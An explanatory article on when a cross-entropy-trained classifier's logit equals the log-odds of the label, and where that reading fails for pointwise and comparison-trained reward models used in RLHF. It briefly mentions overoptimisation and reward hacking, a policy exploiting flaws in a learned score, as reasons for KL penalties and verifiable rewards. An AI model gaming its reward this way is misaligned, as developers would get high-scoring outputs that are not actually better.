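# Reading a Cross-Entropy-Trained Classifier's Logit as Log-Odds, and the Limits of That Reading for Reward Models

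## Labels, logits, cross-entropy and reward models

A binary classifier estimates which of two labels applies to an input, such as spam or not spam, or correct or incorrect. Most modern classifiers first compute a single real number, the logit, and then convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. Engineers usually train these models by minimising cross-entropy loss, and many read the resulting logit as the log-odds of the label given the input. This reading also matters for reward models, which are classifiers of this sort that developers use to train chatbots. The training pushes a language model towards outputs with a high score.

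### Probability, odds and the logit

A reader labels an email $x$ with $y = 1$ if they consider it spam and $y = 0$ if not. Readers disagree, so the same email can get either label. The label probability $\eta(x)$ is the probability that $y = 1$ given $x$, under the process that produced the data. If nine in ten of the readers who supply labels would mark this email as spam, then $\eta(x) = 0.9$. This probability depends on the labelling process as well as the email, so it can change if the readers or their instructions change.

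The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.91 |

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative values mean the event is less likely than not. Adding about 2.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, the log-odds go to minus or plus infinity, so no finite value represents certainty. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns log-odds back into a probability, so $\sigma(2.20) \approx 0.9$.

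The logit $f(x)$ is the number that a classifier outputs before the sigmoid, and $q(x) = \sigma(f(x))$ is the probability that it predicts. Statisticians use "logit" for the log-odds function itself, which makes "the logit is the log-odds" sound like a tautology. It is one for the model's own prediction, because the sigmoid and the log-odds are inverse functions, so $f(x)$ always equals the log-odds of $q(x)$. This holds even for a network with random weights, whose logits carry no information about spam. The substantive claim is about the log-odds of the label probability $\eta(x)$, which is a fact about emails and readers. From here on, "logit" means the model's output, and unqualified "log-odds" means the log-odds of $\eta(x)$.

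### Cross-entropy, on a population and on a sample

The cross-entropy loss on one example is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. Suppose the logit for an email is 2.20, so the model predicts spam with probability 0.9. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ if the reader marks the email as spam and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$ if the reader does not. A wrong prediction has a larger loss when the model is more confident. With a logit of 4.60, the model would predict spam with probability 0.99, and the loss if the reader did not mark the email as spam would be $-\ln 0.01 = 4.605$.

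Cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. A classifier's population risk is its expected loss over the distribution that generates the data. Nobody can compute it for real emails, because nobody has that distribution. Training instead minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over the finite training set. Course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, define the training loss this way, as the negative log-likelihood of the training data divided by the number of examples. Most of the difficulties discussed later depend on the distinction between these two risks.

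Expected loss and average loss on a sample can rank predictions differently. Let $\eta(x) = 0.9$ for some email, and compare a prediction of 0.9 with a prediction of 0.99. The expected loss of the first is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325$, which is lower than the second's 0.470. But if we collect ten independent labels for that email, all ten are 1 with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. On that sample, the average loss is 0.105 for the correct prediction and 0.010 for the overconfident one.

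### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs for which it predicts the probability $v$, a fraction $v$ have label 1. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that about 40% of the inputs with a prediction of 0.4 should have label 1. Calibration differs from accuracy. Suppose that half of all emails have $\eta(x) = 0.9$ and the other half have $\eta(x) = 0.1$. A model that predicts 0.5 for every email is perfectly calibrated, since half of all emails are spam, but it is useless for sorting mail. A model with a logit of $+22$ on the first half and $-22$ on the second sorts as well as any model can, with 90% of its decisions correct, but it is badly calibrated because it predicts probabilities very close to 1 and 0 when the true ones are 0.9 and 0.1. Calibration is also a weaker condition than the logit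 being equal to the true log-odds. The constant model is calibrated, but its logit is 0 everywhere, while the true log-odds are 2.20 or $-2.20$.

### Two kinds of reward model

A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs, and its scores are then used to train a model or select outputs. Developers usually build one from a language model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common design, which adds a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. The input $x$ is now a prompt and a response. The number's meaning depends on the labels and the loss.

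A pointwise reward model learns from a yes-or-no label for each single output. An early example comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, who wanted a model that could judge answers to grade-school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. On these labels they trained a "verifier", which outputs the probability that a solution is correct. The standard loss for a model of this kind, which Lambert gives for what he calls outcome reward models, is cross-entropy on the label:

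$$L_{\text{pointwise}} = -\,y \ln \sigma(f(x)) - (1-y)\ln\bigl(1 - \sigma(f(x))\bigr)$$

Only the term for the label that occurred contributes to the loss. Many implementations compute a logit after every token (a word or piece of a word) and average the loss over the response. Process reward models apply the same idea to each step in a chain of reasoning, where each step has its own label.

The labelling rule affects what the logit can mean. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and still count as correct, so the label probability is the probability of a matching final answer, regardless of the reasoning. Once a solution is complete, its final answer settles the label, so $\eta(x)$ is exactly 0 or 1 and the true log-odds are infinite. A finite logit on a finished solution therefore reflects the verifier's limited ability to check arithmetic.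 On a half-written solution, $\eta(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the language model could still reach a right or wrong answer.

Most chatbot requests have no final answer to check, so developers use comparisons. A comparison-trained reward model gives each response a reward $r$ and learns to predict which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choices, in which the log-odds of preferring response $A$ to response $B$ equal $A$'s reward minus $B$'s.

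$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ preferred to } B)}{P(B \text{ preferred to } A)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

If $A$ is the response that the judge chose, the loss is

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(r(A) - r(B)\bigr)$$

This is cross-entropy again, with the difference between two rewards in place of the logit. A difference of 2.20 corresponds to a prediction that nine in ten judges would pick $A$. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, states explicitly that "the difference in rewards represents the log odds" that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. The InstructGPT team asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

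Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally contested, about 84% of labellers would prefer the same response in each pair, and the true reward gap would be about 1.6. Real pairs vary, so this is only a rough guide to scale, but it suggests that a calibrated model trained on comparisons should often output modest gaps.

Practitioners sometimes also call the single score of a comparison-trained model a logit. Lambert writes that such a model outputs the relative likelihood of a text being chosen "as a single logit". But the loss constrains only the differences between rewards, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged, so a single score does not have the meaning that a pointwise logit could have. This is true even when the pairs are made of correct and incorrect answers, because, as Lambert points out, a model trained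 on such pairs with the comparison loss is still a Bradley–Terry model.

### How a language model learns from the score

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, the reference policy $\pi_0$. Developers collect judgements of its outputs and fit a reward model to them. They then let the language model answer prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its simplest form the objective for the new policy $\pi$ is

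$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The InstructGPT team added this KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising and the quality of the answers does not.

A simpler use is to select among the language model's outputs without training it further. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. This selection depends only on the order of the scores. The objective above also depends on their size because it weighs reward against divergence, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples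 a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. This removes the zero point and the unit of the score but keeps the relative spacing.

### Reward models beside automatic checks

Many developers now do without a reward model when a program can check the answer. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) defines as replacing the reward model with a verification function and rewarding the policy only for verifiably correct responses. The paper's stated motive is to avoid reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in a learned score. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose RLVR training prompts all have answers a program can check. It adds another reason, that the noise of a separately trained reward model "could dominate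 the gradient signal".

Practice is divided on tasks without such a check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models even for these tasks. The language model itself acts as the judge, using written rubrics, and DeepSeek also trains its judging by reinforcement learning. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a rubric-based system too, but acknowledges that scalar reward models "remain the standard reward interface in RLHF pipelines". That acknowledgment deserves some weight because it comes from people proposing an alternative.

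Recent recipes use both binary cross-entropy and Bradley–Terry losses. Tencent's Yuanbao team, in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), checks answers by exact matching where it can and runs generated code against test cases. For free-form answers in mathematics, logic and science, it trains pointwise models with binary cross-entropy to predict whether an answer means the same as the reference solution. For search tasks, it trains a Bradley–Terry model on pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, uses a publicly available Bradley–Terry model in an RLHF stage, alongside reinforcement learning on reasoning and code. It warns that the model's scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always go with a better response. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a small pointwise verifier with a sigmoid and binary cross-entropy, then uses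 its scores to weight the votes among several candidate solutions. The paper calls each one a "probability-like score" rather than a probability.

### The claim under examination

Whether such a score can be read as a probability, and its logit as log-odds, depends on what training minimised and over which functions. The model class is the set of functions that the chosen architecture and parameters can represent, and for any real network it leaves out a great many. Błasiok and colleagues state that in the ideal case, where the class contains all predictors, the true label probability has the lowest expected loss under any proper loss. For cross-entropy, this means that if $f$ minimises the population risk over an unrestricted model class, then $f(x) = \ln\bigl(\eta(x)/(1-\eta(x))\bigr)$ for essentially every input $x$ that the data-generating process can produce.

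## Why expected cross-entropy is minimised by the conditional log-odds

The proof needs only one-variable calculus. In an unrestricted model class, the logit for each email can be chosen independently, so the expected loss can be minimised separately for each one.

### The minimum at a single input

Fix an input $x$, write $\eta$ for its label probability $\eta(x)$, and let $t$ be a candidate logit. If the label turns out to be 0, the loss is $-\ln(1-\sigma(t)) = \ln(1+e^t)$. If it turns out to be 1, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(t) = \ln(1+e^{-t})$, which equals $\ln(1+e^t) - t$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected loss:

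$$\ell(t) = \eta\,[\ln(1+e^t) - t] + (1-\eta)\ln(1+e^t) = \ln(1+e^t) - \eta t$$

The derivative of $\ln(1+e^t)$ is $e^t/(1+e^t)$, which is $\sigma(t)$, so

$$\ell'(t) = \sigma(t) - \eta$$

The slope is the predicted probability minus the true one. It is zero exactly when $\sigma(t) = \eta$, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The second derivative, $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, is positive everywhere, so the curve is strictly convex and this point is its only minimum. For the email that nine in ten readers would mark as spam, the expected loss is 0.693 at a logit of 0. It falls to 0.327 at 2 and 0.325 at 2.20, then rises to 0.349 at 3.

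The population risk is the average of these expected losses over all inputs. A function $f^*$ that equals the log-odds at every input minimises each expected loss, so it also minimises the average. Any function that differs from $f^*$ on a set of inputs with positive probability has a strictly higher risk.

### The excess risk is an expected KL divergence

At the minimum, the expected loss is $-\eta\ln\eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$, the entropy of the label. This is the part of the loss that comes from the readers' disagreement, and no classifier can remove it. For $\eta = 0.9$ it is 0.325 nats, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Subtracting the entropy from the expected loss of a prediction $q = \sigma(t)$ leaves

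$$\eta\ln\frac{\eta}{q} + (1-\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-q} = \mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q)$$

This is the same KL divergence that appears in the RLHF objective, here between two distributions over a single yes-or-no label. Averaging over inputs, with $R$ for the population risk, gives

$$R(f) - R(f^*) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\eta(x)\,\|\,q(x))\bigr]$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. This proves the claim a second time, without calculus. The divergence also measures how much each wrong prediction raises the expected loss above its minimum. Predicting 0.99 for the email with $\eta = 0.9$ raises it by 0.144 nats.

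A test set estimates $R(f)$, but splitting that estimate into entropy and excess requires knowing $\eta$, which the test set doesn't provide. For example, a test loss of 0.325 could come from a perfect model of emails that all have $\eta = 0.9$, or from a model that predicts 0.72 for emails that every reader marks as spam.

### Proper losses and the same minimiser

Cross-entropy shares this minimiser with a large family of losses, called strictly proper, for which no other prediction has as low an expected loss as the true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the theory to meteorology. In 1950 Brier, looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, proposed the squared error between the predicted probability and the outcome. McCarthy gave the first clear definition of a proper loss in 1956.

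Squared error meets this condition. If the model predicts $q$, its expected squared error is

$$\eta(1-q)^2 + (1-\eta)q^2 = (q-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

Expected squared error is also minimised at $q = \eta$, so a classifier trained with squared error on the sigmoid of its logit has the same ideal logit as one trained on cross-entropy.

A geometric picture due to Savage (1971) covers all such losses at once. Take any strictly convex curve $G$ over the interval from 0 to 1, and draw its tangent at the prediction $q$. Let the expected score, with high scores now being good, be the height of that tangent at the true probability:

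$$G(q) + G'(q)(\eta - q)$$

A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The expected score is therefore highest when $q = \eta$, and a wrong prediction lowers it by the vertical gap at $\eta$ between the curve and its tangent at $q$. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gave a rigorous version of Savage's result, proving that every strictly proper score has this form under a mild regularity condition. For cross-entropy, $G$ is the negative of the entropy and the gap is the KL divergence, while for squared error the gap is a squared distance. The slope $G'(q)$ for cross-entropy is $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which is the log-odds of $q$.

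Some familiar objectives fall outside the family. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every prediction above 0.5 has the same expected accuracy on an email with $\eta = 0.9$. The hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, has its minimum at $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which label is more likely, so a score trained with it can't be read as log-odds even in the ideal case.

Two losses with the same minimiser can behave differently in training. When a sigmoid converts the logit to $q$, the slope of the expected squared error with respect to the logit is $2(q-\eta)q(1-q)$. Suppose $\eta = 0.9$ and the model starts with a logit of $-10$. The slope is then about $-0.00008$ for squared error and $-0.9$ for cross-entropy, so gradient descent on squared error would barely move the logit away from a confident mistake. Waghmare and Ziegel similarly note that proper losses with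 the same ideal solution regularise differently on finite samples.

### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that the logit can be set independently at each input. In a real network, changing one weight changes the logits of many inputs, so the best function the network can represent may differ from the true log-odds. The argument also assumes the exact expectation rather than an average over a finite sample of labels. If ten readers happen to agree about an email with $\eta = 0.9$, the logit that best fits those ten labels is infinite.

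Here $x$ is whatever input the classifier receives. If a spam filter reads only subject lines, its ideal logit is the log-odds given the subject line. This is the log-odds of the average probability across emails with that subject line, which can be far from the average of their log-odds. For example, if two equally common emails share a subject line, one with $\eta = 0.999$ and the other with $\eta = 0.5$, their average probability is about 0.75, which gives a logit of 1.10, while the average of their log-odds is 3.45.

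The result also applies only where the data distribution puts mass. In Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem, the prediction has to match the true conditional distribution only "almost surely" under the distribution of inputs. If the training distribution contains no emails in Finnish, two functions that differ only on Finnish emails have the same population risk, so minimising that risk does not favour either.

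The result formally covers very rare inputs, since their probability is positive, but errors on them barely increase the population risk. Suppose that on a set of inputs with total probability one in a million, the true probability is 0.01 and the model predicts 0.99. The divergence on those inputs is 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.0000045 nats to the population risk.

A finite minimiser exists only if $\eta$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. When $\eta = 1$, the expected loss is $\ln(1+e^{-t})$, which is 0.0067 at a logit of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and keeps falling towards zero as $t$ increases without reaching it. When $\eta = 0$, the expected loss is $\ln(1+e^{t})$, which falls in the same way as $t$ decreases. For the finished mathematics solutions that Cobbe and colleagues labelled, $\eta$ is either 0 or 1, so no finite minimiser exists.

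### How the mix of labels shifts the logit

Label probabilities depend on how common each label is in the training data, and engineers often change that on purpose. Let $\pi$ be the share of examples with label 1. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$f^*(x) = \ln\frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

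The first term is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the input is under one label than under the other. The second term, the log prior odds, is the same for every input. Rebalancing the classes changes only the second term, as long as the examples within each class stay representative.

Suppose 10% of the mail reaching an inbox is spam, and engineers train a filter on a half-spam dataset made by keeping all the spam and one in nine of the legitimate messages. Consider a message nine times as likely among spam as among legitimate mail. In the balanced dataset, its log-odds of being spam are $\ln 9 + 0 \approx 2.20$, a probability of 0.9. In the inbox, they are $\ln 9 + \ln(1/9) = 0$, a probability of 0.5. Subtracting $\ln 9$ from every logit corrects the filter exactly. Without the correction, half of the messages it rates as 90% likely to be spam would be legitimate.

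Weighting the loss has the same effect as resampling. If the loss on examples labelled 1 is multiplied by $w$, setting the derivative to zero gives the original log-odds plus $\ln w$. Neither method changes the ranking of inputs, so a filter that only ranks mail needs no correction.

The shift is constant when selection depends only on the label. If engineers keep an example with probability $s_1(x)$ when its label is 1 and $s_0(x)$ when it is 0, the shift is $\ln(s_1(x)/s_0(x))$, which can vary between inputs. For example, discarding mostly easy legitimate messages to make the training set more challenging raises the logits of those messages more than others. Subtracting a single constant can't undo this, and the ranking of messages can change too.

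Some statisticians train classifiers to obtain the first term. Dalmasso, Izbicki and Lee (2020), in *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting*, study scientific simulators that can generate data but have no formula for its likelihood. They train a classifier to distinguish simulated data from draws of a reference distribution, and they choose the share $p$ of examples that are simulated. In all their experiments $p$ is one half, so the prior odds are 1 and the ideal logit is the log likelihood ratio. To compare two settings of the simulator, they take the ratio of the odds for each setting, which cancels the prior odds for any $p$.

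They also prove that their logit-based test statistic equals the classical likelihood ratio statistic if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, but the test's validity does not depend on that condition. They use a separate set of simulations to determine the cut-off for rejecting a hypothesis, so badly estimated odds make the test less powerful without making it invalid, as long as the cut-off is well estimated.

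### Why a small excess loss can hide a large logit error

A model can have nearly minimal expected loss and still have inaccurate logits when the answer is nearly certain. At the minimum, the curvature of the expected loss is $\eta(1-\eta)$, so a small logit error $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\eta(1-\eta)\delta^2$. This curvature is 0.25 when $\eta = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 when $\eta = 0.999$.

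If an email has $\eta = 0.999$ and the model predicts 0.99, the true log-odds are 6.91 and the logit is 4.60, an error of 2.31. The table gives the excess expected loss, in nats, for a logit error of this size at four label probabilities.

| Label probability | True log-odds | Logit 2.31 too low | Logit 2.31 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.415 | 0.137 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
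| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0067 | 0.0014 |

The same logit error raises expected cross-entropy about 83 times as much at a label probability of 0.5 as it does when the label probability is 0.999 and the model predicts 0.99. When the label probability is near 1, overconfidence raises the loss less than an equal logit error towards underconfidence, because the loss curves less as the logit grows.

This happens even though cross-entropy is unusually strict about extreme probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that writes a large class of proper losses as a weighted sum over decision thresholds. A threshold $c$ stands for a choice such as "delete the email if the probability of spam exceeds $c$". Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while cross-entropy gives threshold $c$ the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale this weighting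 is exactly even, and the excess loss becomes an area:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,\sigma(t)) = \int_{t^*}^{t} (\sigma(s) - \eta)\,ds$$

Here $t^*$ is the true log-odds. Every unit of log-odds counts equally, but the height of the area at each point is only the difference between two probabilities. Above $t^*$ that difference is less than $1-\eta$, so a logit that is too high by $\delta$ adds less than $(1-\eta)\delta$ to the expected cross-entropy. With $\eta = 0.999$, a logit of 20 is too high by 13.1 but adds only 0.012 nats. Squared error would penalise mistakes near certainty even less. For example, predicting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.999 adds 0.00008 to the expected squared error.

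A small excess loss at an input guarantees that the predicted probability there is nearly right. Pinsker's inequality implies that $\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,q) \geq 2(q-\eta)^2$, so an excess of 0.0067 nats limits the error in probability to 0.058. The logit has no comparable guarantee because it changes rapidly when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes it by less than 0.01 but increases the logit by 4.6.

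### Choosing the best option

Many uses of a classifier only require it to pick the best of several candidates, and a small excess loss is enough for it to do this almost as well as possible. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study software agents that write many candidate machine-learning programs and normally have to run each one, sometimes for hours, to find the best. They use cross-entropy on the actual winners to train a "world reward model", which reads the candidates and predicts which would score highest if run. They prove that if the model's excess cross-entropy is $\varepsilon$, its accuracy at picking the winner is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below that of the best possible selector.

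Suppose candidate $i$ truly has the best chance of winning, $\eta_i$, but the model gives its highest probability to candidate $j$. The accuracy lost is $\eta_i - \eta_j$. Since the model's probabilities satisfy $w_i \leq w_j$, this loss is at most $|\eta_i - w_i| + |\eta_j - w_j|$. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\eta\,\|\,w)}$. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the average accuracy lost over instances is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

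With two candidates, the bound is nearly exact when both are almost equally likely to win. If the first candidate wins with probability 0.55 and the model gives it just under 0.5, the model picks the wrong candidate and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy. The excess loss is 0.0050 nats, so the bound is 10.0 points, and the logit error is 0.20. Predicting 0.99 for a true probability of 0.999 gives a slightly larger excess loss and a logit error more than ten times as large, but it loses no accuracy because the model still picks the right candidate.

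The bound guarantees little about a particular trained model. Lee and colleagues point out that it holds at the population level and does not cover sample size. It also depends on the excess cross-entropy $\varepsilon$, which nobody can observe. Their trained selector, ForeCritic, has a cross-entropy of 0.433 nats on 12,438 held-out pairs of programs. If all of that were excess, the bound would permit a loss of 93 percentage points, whereas ForeCritic picks the better program 79.4% of the time. To guarantee a loss of at most one point, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00005 nats.

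The bound concerns how often the selector picks the winner, but a candidate that wins more often can have a lower expected score. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one candidate always scores 0.6 and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its expected score is about 0.31.

Their experiments also use the model in ways that depend on the size of the logit. In the agent ForeAgent, the selector eliminates a losing candidate only when the winner's probability reaches 0.7. In the agent AIDE, each new program's score includes its log-odds of beating the current best, and the agent uses these scores to choose which program to improve next. An error of 2.31 in a confident comparison enters such a score directly, and the $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ bound does not limit it.

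## What a reward model trained on comparisons can identify

The argument for single labels also applies to comparisons if the input is the whole pair. Given a prompt with two responses, $A$ and $B$, label the pair 1 if a judge prefers $A$, and let $\eta(A,B)$ be the probability of that label. A classifier that takes both responses as input and can output any logit for any pair minimises expected cross-entropy when its logit is the log-odds of $\eta(A,B)$. A comparison-trained reward model scores each response separately, so its logit for the pair must be $r(A)-r(B)$. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, this restriction does not raise the minimum expected cross-entropy, because some reward function makes the difference equal the log-odds for every pair. Minimising the population risk then recovers the differences, but not the rewards themselves.

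### The offset that comparisons leave free

The constant that the comparison loss ignores can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding any function $c(s)$ of the prompt $s$ to the reward of every response to $s$ leaves the reward differences unchanged, so the loss stays the same on any dataset that compares responses to the same prompt. Scores of 3.2 and 1.0 fit as well as scores of 103.2 and 101.0, but the sigmoid turns the first pair into 0.96 and 0.73 and the second pair into numbers indistinguishable from 1. No amount of such data favours either pair, so a single score is not the log-odds of any event. In a real network, the offset comes from the initial weights, the regularisation and the training on other prompts. A developer can give the score a meaning by choosing a fixed reference response for each prompt and subtracting its reward. The result is the log-odds that a judge prefers the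 response to that reference.

Unlike the score of a comparison-trained model, a pointwise reward model's logit can't be shifted by a constant without changing every probability the model predicts. Suppose that 5% of graders would accept response $A$ to a hard question and 1% would accept response $B$. The log-odds of acceptance are $-2.94$ and $-4.60$, a gap of 1.65. On an easy question with acceptance rates of 99% and 95%, the log-odds are 4.60 and 2.94, and the gap is again 1.65.

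Now turn these judgements into comparisons. Let separate graders judge the two responses, and keep the pair only if they accept exactly one. With acceptance probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the odds that the accepted response is $A$ are

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two pointwise log-odds, so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. But a model trained on these pairs would learn a gap of 1.65 for both questions, and that gap would not distinguish a pair of poor answers from a pair of good ones.

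The missing offset doesn't affect how a policy chooses among responses to one prompt. The optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective weights each response by $\pi_0(y \mid s)\,e^{r(s,y)/\beta}$. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies all these weights by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged. The offset matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every training example that scores below zero.

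### When no reward function fits the preferences

Nine responses to one prompt form 36 pairs, each with its own log-odds, but a reward function has only eight free differences to match them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add along a chain. If judges prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.7 and $B$ to $C$ with probability 0.7, the model implies that they prefer $A$ to $C$ with probability 0.84. If the true figure is 0.7, the model is false, even though the three responses have a clear order.

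A cycle breaks it completely. Suppose judges prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$, each with probability 0.7. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the three sum to 2.54. But reward differences around a cycle always sum to zero:

$$[r(A)-r(B)]+[r(B)-r(C)]+[r(C)-r(A)] = 0$$

To find the best fit, recall that the slope of the expected loss for one pair is the predicted probability minus the true one. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, setting the total slope for each response $a$ to zero gives

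$$\sum_{b \neq a}\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr) = \sum_{b \neq a}\eta(a,b)$$

At the minimum of the expected loss, then, each response's predicted wins equal its expected wins. In the cycle, every response wins one match-up with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, so its expected wins total 1. With equal rewards, the model predicts 0.5 for each match-up, which also totals 1. Since the loss is convex, equal rewards are the best fit. The model's expected loss is then 0.693 nats, and more comparisons would not lower it to the 0.611 that a classifier taking both responses as input could reach.

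The fit also depends on how often the developers compare each pair. If they collect twice as many comparisons of $A$ with $B$ as of every other pair, the best-fitting rewards become about 0.16 for $A$, 0 for $C$ and $-0.16$ for $B$. The model then predicts that $A$ beats $C$ with probability 0.54, although judges prefer $C$ 70% of the time.

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. If a third of judges rank the responses $A, B, C$, a third $B, C, A$ and a third $C, A, B$, then $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$, each with probability 2/3. Consistent judges cannot push all three probabilities above 2/3, so if all three are 0.7, some judges must contradict themselves.

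Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, give one set of assumptions under which the Bradley–Terry model is true. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal error to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, which happens if the errors are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution. If the difference is instead standard normal, the result is Thurstone's model, and a preference probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.28 rather than 2.20. The two models are hard to tell apart from moderate preferences. In the chain above, where two links have probability 0.7, Thurstone's model predicts 0.853 for $A$ over $C$ and Bradley–Terry predicts 0.845.

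Independent errors are the least plausible assumption for text, because two responses can be near copies. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, study what happens when annotators choose from longer lists. If 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's fuller answers to GPT-3.5's terse ones, the log-odds from pairs are 0.85 in GPT-4's favour. If annotators instead choose among one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, the 70% split their choices three ways, so each GPT-4 response wins 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 response wins 30%. The standard fit then scores the GPT-3.5 response 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 response. Xu and colleagues report this reversal in an experiment with real responses from the two models, but say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual recipe, which collects pairs.

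### Whose log-odds the model learns

Developers usually pool the judgements of many annotators and drop their identities. Suppose half the annotators prefer $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.55. A randomly chosen annotator prefers $A$ with probability 0.75, so the pooled log-odds are 1.10. The two groups' own log-odds are 2.94 and 0.20, which average 1.57. Cross-entropy pushes the reward gap toward the pooled value, as it did for the spam filter that could read only subject lines. A gap of 1.10 is correct for a randomly chosen annotator but doesn't match the log-odds of either group.

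Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that with unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and an unrestricted reward function, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count, which corresponds to the voting rule of the same name, is the average probability that it is preferred to the other responses.

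This follows from the equation for matching wins. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each response were also compared with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has more expected wins. This reasoning holds for any preference probabilities, including the cycle, where all three responses have a Borda count of 0.5.

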